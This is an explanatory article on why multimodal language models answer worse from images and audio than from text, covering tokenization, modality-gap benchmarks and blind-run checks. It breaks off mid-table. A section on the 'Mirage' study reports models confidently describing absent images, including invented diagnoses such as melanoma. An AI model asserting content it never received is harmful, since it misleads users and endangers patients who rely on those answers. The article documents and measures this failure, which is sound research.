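# Why language models see and hear less well than they read, and what that means for claims of general intelligence

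## How do language models take in pictures and sound, and what does it mean to say that they lag?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. The first such models accepted only text. The leading ones now also accept images, and some accept video and sound. These are called multimodal models, and each kind of input (text, image, video, sound) is called a modality. Many multimodal models still answer worse from a picture or a recording than from writing, and they do much worse than people on some visual tasks that people find easy. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model to read a screen or handle a phone call. It also matters to the dispute over whether such systems already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, though definitions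 differ.

"Lag" can mean at least three things, and a model can lag in one of these ways but not the others. Knowing how a picture gets into a language model helps explain why.

### One picture, step by step

A language model takes in everything as tokens. In writing, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary, where every entry has its own list of numbers, and then works with those numbers. Pictures have no ready-made vocabulary, so they need extra machinery. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical arrangement with three parts. These are an encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers; a projector (called a "merger" in the report), which converts those lists into a form the language model can take in; and the language model itself, or backbone.

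Suppose the picture is a screenshot 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. The software first stretches it to 1288 by 728, because this model needs both sides to be multiples of 28. It then cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 92 across and 52 down, for a total of 4,784. The encoder, a neural network of 32 layers, produces a list of 1,280 numbers for each patch. As it does so, it mixes in information from other patches, so the numbers for one corner of a face also depend on the rest of the face.

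The projector then turns each group of four neighbouring patches into a single list of numbers, called an image token. This list is the same length as the one the backbone uses for a piece of text (3,584 numbers in the mid-sized version of the model). The 4,784 patches become 1,196 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. These join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence. The backbone processes this sequence and writes its answer token by token, as it would for a question in plain text.

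The backbone never receives pixels, so if the encoder or the projector drops a detail, the backbone can guess at it but can't recover it from the image.

### What a picture costs, and what the same words cost

Claude and GPT-6 Astra use roughly as many tokens as Qwen for the same screenshot. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives one token per 28-by-28-pixel block, rounding up on each side, for a total of 46 × 26 = 1,196. OpenAI uses 32-by-32-pixel blocks, which gives 40 × 23 = 920 blocks, billed as 1,104 tokens on GPT-6 Astra. The companies' guides cover patch sizes and prices but don't describe the architecture, so the three-part description above is well supported for open models but only a reasonable guess for closed ones.

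Other designs use considerably fewer tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that, for a picture of 896 by 896 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL uses 1,024 tokens and its successor Qwen3-VL uses 784. Google's open model Gemma 3 uses 256. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's encoder starts from 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the same size as Qwen2.5-VL's, and the model then averages them in blocks of sixteen, so each token represents 56 by 56 pixels. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains for patch sizes, smaller units keep finer detail but make the sequence longer and require more computation.

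Some detail is lost before an image reaches the encoder. Anthropic's guide lists a maximum image size for each model, and the software shrinks anything larger. It reduces a 3840-by-2160 picture to 2576 by 1449 on recent Claude models, which leaves 45% of the pixels, and to 1456 by 819 on older ones, which leaves 14%. Small print in a large scan may become unreadable as a result.

English text takes very roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 60-word arithmetic problem takes about 80 tokens when typed. The screenshot, at 1,196 tokens, would use about fifteen times as many to show the same problem in black on white. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used the same canvas size to test models on text shown as a picture. When a model has trouble with the 60-word problem in that form, a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the reason.

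When a screen holds about 900 words, the text and a picture of the screen both take 1,196 tokens. With more words, the picture takes fewer tokens than the text. Nine hundred words would fit on the screen at about 10 by 17 pixels per character, which is small but legible to a person. Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which drawing long texts as images halved the number of tokens.

### Ten seconds of speech

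Language models take in sound the same way as pictures, but through a different encoder. In Qwen3.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts text, images, video and sound, the software resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second, then calculates the strength of the sound in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech become a chart with 1,000 columns, which the encoder compresses into about 62 tokens, each covering 16 columns, or 160 milliseconds (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026).

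The text rate in the table comes from *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (Ye, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which found an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in the transcripts of 960 hours of English speech, or about 33 for ten seconds of talk. The rates for the encoders of Whisper, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni come from *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), and those for Gemini come from Google's developer documentation. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser, and many other models borrow its encoder.

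| Form of the ten seconds | Tokens per second | Tokens in all | Tokens per text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper encoder | 50 | 500 | 15 |
| Gemini | 32 | 320 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25 | 250 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | 125 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | 62.5 | 1.9 |
| Transcript | 3.32 | 33 | 1 |

The Qwen figures have halved with each generation. A projector can also cut the number of tokens further before they reach the backbone, and some designs use fewer tokens per second than text would. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company Naver that compresses a video's soundtrack to one token per second, about a third of what a transcript of the speech would need.

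Audio, like pictures, loses some information before it reaches the model. Google's software merges all the channels of a recording into one, which removes anything a stereo recording held about where a sound came from.

Video uses by far the most tokens of any input. Qwen3.5-Omni can hold 256,000 tokens at once, enough for more than ten hours of sound but only about 400 seconds of 720p video. Even that video is sampled at one frame per second, so anything that happens between frames never reaches the model.

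### Attached encoders, joint training and cascades

There are two main ways of building such a model. One is to attach an encoder to a finished language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built this way. The first stage trains only the projector, on 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and pictures of text, while the encoder and the backbone stay frozen. The next stages train all three parts together, first on about a trillion tokens of mixed pictures and text, then on about another trillion with longer inputs. Before this joint training, the backbone had already learned its language, and most of what it knew about the world, from text.

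The other way is to mix the modalities from early on. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes adding pictures and sound early in text pretraining as a key ingredient. Text pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model acquires most of its abilities. The Naver model went further by using discrete tokens for text, images and sound in its first training stage, so that a piece of a picture became an entry in a vocabulary, much as a word is.

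Companies often call models of this second kind "native", but such models can still use separate encoders for images and sound. Both Qwen Omni models do, and Qwen3-Omni's image encoder comes directly from Qwen3-VL. When OpenAI describes its gpt-realtime and gpt-audio models as "natively multimodal", it means that they take in and produce both sound and text, which leaves open how it trained them. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3-Omni shows no loss in any modality compared with text-only or vision-only models of the same size. A model could meet that standard and still answer far better from writing than from a picture.

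An older alternative for speech is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and, if the user wants to hear the answer, a third program reads it aloud. This keeps the text model's reasoning intact, but it is slow, mistakes in the transcript carry through to the answer, and tone of voice is lost in transcription. Models that process sound directly are supposed to fix these problems.

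Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked when the cure should make any difference. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the right answer, and let *I* stand for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. What the sound adds over the transcript is then

$$\Delta I = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y).$$

This is close to zero for a factual question, because the words are enough to answer it, but it should be well above zero for detecting sarcasm. Billa predicted that when it is near zero, a direct speech model and a cascade with the same backbone should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

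One direct model, Ultravox, behaved nearly like a cascade. Billa compared it with a cascade of Whisper and the same language model that Ultravox contains. When sorting spoken news items by topic, the two had an agreement score of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript in Ultravox's intermediate layers. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged more from its own cascade, with a score of 0.54 on judging sentiment. Direct models therefore differ in how directly they process sound, and some are close to being cascades with the transcription step hidden. All the models in this test are small or old by the standard of late 2026, and the result may not carry over to the newest ones.

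Cascades are still in use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers a pipeline of separate stages, a single voice model, and a hybrid in which one model carries on the conversation while a separate backend does the work.

### Three ways to fall behind

The first comparison sets a model against itself. Give it the same questions twice, once as text and once as a picture or a recording, and subtract:

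modality gap = accuracy on text − accuracy on the same content as image or sound.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, write this question by question. With *N* questions, let *t* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly from text and 0 if not, and let *s* be the same for speech. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_i - s_i).$$

Questions that a model gets right from both text and speech, or wrong from both, don't affect the gap between its two scores. On 1,000 puzzles from a reasoning test, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 correctly only from speech, which makes the gap (233 − 107) / 1,000, or 12.6 points. The two results therefore differed on 340 questions, and speech did better on nearly a third of those, though some of that may be noise. The gap also depends on the task. In a breakdown of the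 test by type of puzzle, it was zero for following directions and 37.6 points for working out who is lying in a chain of statements.

The formula only makes sense if the two versions carry the same content. Hsu and colleagues also tried questions whose answers can depend on stress, intonation or emotion, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher on these with speech than with text alone. Part of that difference came from how the model formatted its answers, and part came from cues in the sound that the text didn't contain. The same limit applies to most of what people see. A photograph of a crowded street, unlike a page of print, has no exact text equivalent, so the formula can't measure a modality gap for it.

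A model's lag can be measured without a text version of the task by subtracting its score from people's score on the same task. This requires deciding which people to test and how long they may look. The developers' guides give some idea of where to expect errors. Anthropic warns that Claude's counts of many small objects may be off, and OpenAI warns that its models struggle to read the positions on a chessboard.

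The remaining comparison is between a model and its own encoder. A researcher trains a small classifier, or probe, on the encoder's output alone and sees whether it correctly answers questions that the full model gets wrong. If it does, the information got through the encoder but the rest of the model didn't use it. *Words over Pixels?* (Jain, Vatsa and Singh, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that multimodal models often neglect what is in the image and rely on cues in the text. The comparison with a probe isn't quite fair, though, because the probe has been trained on the task and the full model may not have been.

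An invented example shows how the three can differ. The test has 100 pictures of coloured squares in a grid, each with a question about which colour is where. The text version lists the colours row by row. People get 90 right when they look at the pictures.

| Invented model | From text | From picture | Probe on its encoder | Modality gap | Gap to people | Gap to encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
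| A | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Model A sees as well as people do and lags only behind its own excellent reading. Model B has no modality gap, but it is the worst of the three because it does equally badly on both versions of the task. Model C matches both people and its own reading, but fails to use some of the information its encoder captures. Headlines saying that B has closed the modality gap and that B can't see would both be true.

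"Modality gap" also has a geometric meaning, which Hsu and colleagues trace to work by Liang and colleagues in 2022. The lists of numbers inside a model are positions in a space, and models that link images with text place the two kinds of input in separate regions of that space. This gap is a distance between representations, while the one defined above is a difference in accuracy, and narrowing one doesn't necessarily narrow the other. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the representations of speech and text line up well in the middle layers, but the model still answers worse from speech. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech representations at the input layer to have the same average and spread as the text ones, accuracy on the reasoning puzzles fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

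## Does a model answer worse when the same text is shown as a picture?

Models often answer worse when the same text is shown as a picture, but the loss ranges from nothing to more than 60 points, depending on the model, the task and even where the instructions are placed. The simplest way to measure the loss is to print a written question on a blank image, so that both versions contain the same words. Sun and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and six smaller open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Pixtral families.

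The questions came from seven benchmarks. Five are plain text: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The other two are QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), for which the researchers could use images of actual pages.

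Each model received the questions in up to five forms. The first was plain text. The second was an image containing both the question and the instructions, and the third was an image of the question with the instructions given as text. In the fourth, the model had to transcribe the image and solve the problem in a single reply. In the fifth, it only transcribed the image, then received its transcript as a new text question. The percentages of correct answers on GSM8K were as follows.

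| Model | Text | Image | Image, typed instructions | Transcribe and solve in one reply | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
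| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

When the image contained all the text, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points and InternVL3-8B lost 35, while the other five models scored about the same as they did from text or slightly higher. On MMLU, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points and no other model lost more than 8.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the image contained the instructions, but 4.5% when the researchers typed them next to almost the same image. The model's vision can't have changed between the two tests, so a low score from an image isn't by itself evidence of poor vision.

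### Reading the words and using them

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, split the modality gap into two parts. Let $a_{\text{text}}$, $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ be a model's accuracy from the original text, from the image, and from its own transcript of the image. Then

$$a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{image}} = (a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

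The first bracket is the cost of reading, meaning what the model loses when it works from its own transcript. The second is the cost of answering straight from the image instead of from words that the model is able to read there. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, the figures from Sun and colleagues give

$$93.56 - 30.71 = (93.56 - 94.77) + (94.77 - 30.71),$$

or 62.85 = −1.21 + 64.06. So reading is not what fails. The model copied the problems out of the images well enough to solve nearly 95% of them from its copies, yet it solved fewer than a third when it answered from the images directly.

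The second bracket is an imperfect general measure, because giving a model its own transcript also means asking it a new text question. Pixtral solved 3.8% of the problems from the original text and 55.1% from its own transcripts, which can't have contained more information than the original. Something in the form of the new question must have made it work the problems out. GPT-5.2, by contrast, did much worse from its transcripts than from the images, although its score from the images shows that it could read the images.

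Transcription can also lose information the model needs. On HumanEval, several models scored zero when working from their own transcripts, probably because the transcripts dropped the indentation that Python code depends on. Across all models and tasks, the proportion of words a model transcribed wrongly correlated only weakly with its accuracy (−0.24). Sun and colleagues suggest that mistakes in a few crucial symbols, such as a minus sign, may matter more than the total number of mistakes.

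### The missing working

In one GSM8K problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks four miles in the first hour and two in the second, and wants to average four miles an hour over the whole trail. The hiker has six miles and one hour left, so must walk at six miles an hour. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out these steps and got the right answer when given the problem as text, but wrote only "12" when given it as an image.

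Replies were typically shorter when the text was shown as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, and Pixtral's averaged 115 and 23. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input makes models skip step-by-step reasoning, and that this is the main cause of the gap.

They also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories, and human annotators reviewed every change to them. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors from text and 16.7% of errors from images. The share of formatting mistakes rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed. On this reading, an image leaves the model's knowledge and logic intact but removes the working that would have caught arithmetic mistakes.

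The sorting of errors gives that conclusion only modest support. The percentages are shares of a sample of errors, so a type whose share stayed level may still have become more common if total errors rose. The human annotators and GPT-5.2 also agreed only moderately (an agreement score of 0.57 out of 1), and they disagreed most about whether an error was factual or logical. The difference in reply length is better evidence, but Sun and colleagues describe their case as correlational and based on interventions, and they accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

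The prompt may be one of them. It told models to put only the final answer between a pair of tags. They could still write out their working outside the tags, but a model could easily take the prompt as an instruction to answer at once. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have done this even when the questions were given as text, where it scored 19.5% on GSM8K. When Lau and colleagues told the same model to reason step by step, it scored 63.8% on MATH-500, which consists of much harder competition problems.

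The 63-point drop also looks unusual for the Qwen3-VL family. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that showing another set of maths problems as images lowered the scores of two smaller models in the family, by 2.2 points for the 2B model and 1.1 points for the 4B model. GPT-5's score fell by 6.0 points on a larger sample of the same problems.

Skipped working probably accounts for most of the very large losses, but not for the last few points. Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt, and a smaller gap remained. On MATH-500, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 70.9% from images and 76.4% from its own transcripts of the images. Four models lost 7.2 points on average.

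Lau and colleagues add that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong from images. This is less decisive than the model's higher score from its own transcripts. The model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, and it got about 122 of the 500 wrong even from text, compared with 144 from images, so most of those errors have nothing to do with the image.

The gap has not gone away in newer models, at least in those that Lau and colleagues tested:

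| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA, text | GPQA, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |

When the same text was shown as a picture, scores fell by an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA. Lau and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens, which is short for graduate-level science, so the cap may have affected the GPQA scores.

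### Training a model to work from images

If a model can solve a problem but doesn't use that ability when the problem arrives as an image, a little training might be enough to fix this. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve GSM8K training problems from text, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and paired each one with an image of its problem. They then trained the model to write the solution from the image. They kept the encoder frozen, so only the backbone changed. Training on about 7,000 examples took around two hours on one graphics processor.

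After training, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.71% to 92.72% when it read the questions as images, and from 93.56% to 94.09% when it read them as text. A second copy of the model, trained the same way on MMLU questions, also improved on GSM8K. Its gap between text and image accuracy there shrank from 62.9 points to 8.6, which can't have come from learning the format of arithmetic problems.

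Sun and colleagues tried two variations of the training. When they left in the solutions with wrong answers, accuracy from images still reached 91.28%, which is consistent with the model learning a habit of showing its working. When they froze the backbone and trained only the encoder, accuracy reached 85.29%. This suggests that the fault may not lie purely in the backbone's habits, and that whether the model starts to reason depends partly on the form in which the image reaches it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

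Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, collects maths problems that a model solves from text but gets wrong from an image. The model then makes several attempts at each image, and the training rewards the correct ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on images of MATH-500 problems rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, above the 75.5% it had scored from text before the training.

Much of that gain may come from more practice at maths. Lau and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same problems presented as text, and it scored 79.3% when tested on images. The trained model would presumably do better on text too, so comparing its new image score with its old text score can't show how much of the gap closed.

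Training on images of text helped with real pictures, though unevenly. On MathVerse, a test with geometric diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 54.5% to 65.8% after training on problems shown as images, but only to 57.5% after training on the same problems as text. Training on images added 0.9 points on a test of complex charts and 1.4 on a test about the positions of objects in homes. The benefit was largest on problems that require a long calculation after reading the picture.

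### Fonts, sharpness and real pages

Accuracy also depends on how the print looks. Sun and colleagues tried four styles and found that the choice of font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points. White text on black and typewriter-style letters did little harm, while a font that imitates handwriting did by far the most. Models may well be misreading that font, so the finding that they read well enough applies to clean print but may not apply to other styles.

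Most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution but became much less accurate below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adapts to an image's resolution, stayed about as accurate at every resolution. More pixels didn't always help, since a compact version in 10-point type did better than some larger images.

The gap reversed on QASPER, where the images showed real pages of papers. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly from the papers' text and 77.3% from the page images. Four open models scored 10 to 34 points higher with the images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large number of PDF pages in the models' training data.

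When the researchers printed the papers' text on blank images instead, OpenAI's model still rose from about 55% to between 72% and 74% on the full set of questions, nearly as high as the 75% to 77% it reached from real pages. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the look of a real page, possibly a weakness in how the models handled the long text version. The paper is also inconsistent about which questions the main results cover. Its method section excludes questions that depend on figures and tables, but its appendix labels the same results as coming from exactly those questions. If the appendix is right, the pages contained information that the text lacked.

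GPT-5.2 scored about the same from text and images on GSM8K (95.8% and 96.5%) and MMLU (92.3% and 90.9%), but its SQuAD score fell from 97.5% to 85.5% when it had to find answers in a screenshot of a Wikipedia page. Sun and colleagues also list a SQuAD score of 71.69% for screenshots that include the instructions. That can't be an accuracy, because 100 questions marked in half points can only give multiples of 0.5%, and the same number appears in their appendix as a different measure.

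Even the 12-point drop may be due more to the screenshots than to the models. The seven models scored between 80% and 98% when given text, but between 81% and 85.5% when given screenshots with typed instructions. Strong and weak models would score this similarly if some of the answers were missing from the screenshots. The screenshots did cut off some material, and in the one example that Sun and colleagues print, the Wikipedia article is worded differently from the benchmark passage.

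GPT-5.2 also lost 11.7 points on *VISTA-Bench* (2026), another comparison of typed and printed questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6. A figure for a model's modality gap therefore means little unless the test is named.

### Grids of sums

A page of print has one obvious reading order, but the puzzles in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) depend on layout. The paper's benchmark, CrossMath, has 250 number puzzles built like crosswords, with equations that run across and down and share cells. The model fills in the blanks. Each puzzle comes as a text table, as an image, and as both together, and human annotators checked that the versions carry the same information.

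Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus completed 92.8% of the puzzles when given the table and 12.4% when given the image. Given both, it completed 74.8%, so adding an image that contained no new information lowered its score by 18 percentage points. Larger Qwen models did clearly better than smaller ones with the table, but size made no consistent difference with the image.

Xu and colleagues argue that these failures don't come mainly from poor perception. Models could copy the images into tables with few errors, and they were less accurate on blanks that took more steps to work out. But accuracy would also fall with more steps if models misjudged which cells belonged to the same equation. A model that gets each equation right nine times in ten will get a chain of four right only about 66% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B also filled in only 42% of the single-step blanks from the image, so many of its errors didn't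 depend on long chains. The model that Xu and colleagues trained did worse when they removed the borders between cells, which suggests that locating the cells was part of the difficulty.

Training narrowed this gap but did not close it. After training on images of 5,000 other puzzles, the small Qwen3.5-9B completed 50.4% of the puzzles when shown them as images, up from 3.2%. Its score on tables also rose, from 44.0% to 76.4%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 26.

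### Pictures of things instead of words

Printed words and numbers are still symbols, but *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with pictures of what they refer to. In an MMLU question that mentions playing cards, for example, a picture of cards replaces the word. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with about 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average, with drops ranging from 4.2 to 47.4 points.

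Hua and colleagues also tested nine of the models with an image of the printed word in the same place. This separates the effect of using an image from the effect of having to recognise what it shows.

| Model | Typed words | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
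| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

GPT-5.1 lost 0.4 points of accuracy when it had to read the words from images, and a further 7.3 when it had to recognise pictured things instead. Seven of the nine models show the same pattern. The exceptions, LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-1B, are weak models that had already lost most of their accuracy with the printed words. Blank white images of the same size changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra length of the input does not explain the losses.

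Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. But asking three ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. The gap grew by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for the 8B version. Skipping reasoning steps is therefore a poor explanation for this kind of gap, or at least prompting can't fix the problem.

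Unclear pictures could account for part of the 4 to 8 points that the best models lose. Two people who tried to pick the right word for 213 of the pictures from four options succeeded about 90% of the time. The unclear pictures cluster in specialist subjects such as virology, but if they were spread evenly, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one. Models also scored 4.6 points lower with pictures retrieved from a collection than with ones generated for the purpose.

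Training also helped here when it included pictures. Hua and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B about 117,000 extra examples, either as plain text or with some words replaced by pictures. The plain text widened the gap from 23.2 points to 26.8, while the version with pictures narrowed it to 16.7. The gap is the text score minus the picture score, so more text training can make a model's sight look worse even if it hasn't changed.

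### What matched tests leave out

Matched tests of images and speech cover only content that people can write down. For TokenSwap, Hua and colleagues kept a question only if a model could still answer it after captions replaced the pictures, which excludes questions that depend on details a caption would lose. A model could pass all of these tests and still be unable to judge whether two lines cross.

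Even problems that began as text become harder for models when the picture leaves out the words. *GSM8K-V* (2025) redraws GSM8K-style arithmetic problems as series of scenes, so a model has to find the quantities in the drawings. Of 24 models, 20 scored above 90% on the text, but accuracy fell sharply on the scenes. Sun and colleagues' images of the printed problems can't reveal this weakness, because models can still read the words in them.

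The gap on one matched test also does not predict the gap on another. Eight of the models that Hua and colleagues tested already had results on SEAM, an earlier benchmark that compares written notation with images for chess, chemistry, music and graphs. Models that scored high on one test tended to score high on the other, but the correlation between their gaps was almost zero (−0.03). Eight models is a small sample, but the result gives no support to the idea that all these tests measure a single underlying gap.

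We also can't infer what people find hard from a modality gap. *M3Kang* (2026) collects maths problems, some in words alone and others with a figure, along with results from human participants. People did better on the problems with figures, while every model that scored above chance did worse on them.

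## Do high scores on image benchmarks show that a model can see?

High scores on image benchmarks do not alone show that a model can see. Most published vision scores come from tests that pair a picture with a question, and a model can often answer the question without the picture.

The wording of a question may reveal the answer. A question about the chest X-ray of an elderly smoker who is losing weight points to a few diagnoses. The answer options may also reveal it, if three of the four make no sense. Or the picture may only repeat the text, as when a geometry problem states every length that its diagram shows.

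*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models can answer questions without seeing the image, using 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. The researchers gave five models only the text of each question, eight times over. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions in many subjects. The researchers then removed every question that the five models got right more than half the time (or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions), which eliminated 40.7% of the total.

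*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces the problem back to at least 2017, when researchers rebalanced an earlier set of questions about pictures because models could answer so many of them from language alone.

### What the picture adds

The usual check is a blind run, in which the model receives the question and any answer options but no image. The simplest way to use the result is to subtract:

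contribution of the image = accuracy with the image − accuracy in the blind run.

Some researchers divide instead, and report the share of its score that a model keeps when blind. This makes a test look worse than it is if guessing pays well. Suppose a model gets 80% on yes-or-no questions with pictures and 60% without. It has kept 75% of its score, but a coin would have got 50%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by taking the chance score *c* off both numbers:

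$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c} = \frac{60 - 50}{80 - 50} \approx 0.33.$$

The correction can change what we conclude about a benchmark. Before the correction, a small Qwen model kept 83% of its score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, it kept 27% and 66%.

How much the image adds also varies widely with the material. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames, and found that adding the image raised scores by anywhere from 1.2 points in one domain to 77.3 in another. Tests built like MMMU also differ in how easy they are to guess without the images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of this kind, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%.

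### The mirage study

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study published in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested leading models on questions about images without supplying the images or telling the models that they were missing. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an absent image with no sign of doubt.

The researchers wrote Phantom-0 to count mirages. It has 200 questions about pictures that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories. One asks for the number on a licence plate, another for the type of tissue on a slide. The researchers sent each question as plain text with no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that would otherwise have made sense without one. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned that the image was missing nor expressed any uncertainty.

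Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were rarer in the companies' own apps, but they returned when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment.

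The medical version of the experiment used that line from the start. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, although there was none, and asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. This was repeated 200 times for each of five types of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test is harsh because the prompt makes a false statement about an attachment and demands a diagnosis, but a failed upload inside an automated system could produce much the same message, and nobody would see an error.

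Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their scores on average. The researchers didn't change the prompts, so a prompt might still refer to a radiology image that had been removed. The multiple-choice prompts also still included the instruction to pick an answer.

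That figure is not corrected for guessing, and one of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. For three of the benchmarks, the paper also gives the number of questions that three of the models got right blind, which is enough to calculate the correction. These benchmarks are MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with four options per question, and MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) and MicroVQA (microscope images), which have five.

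| Test | Model | With images | Blind | Image adds | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 75% | 64% |
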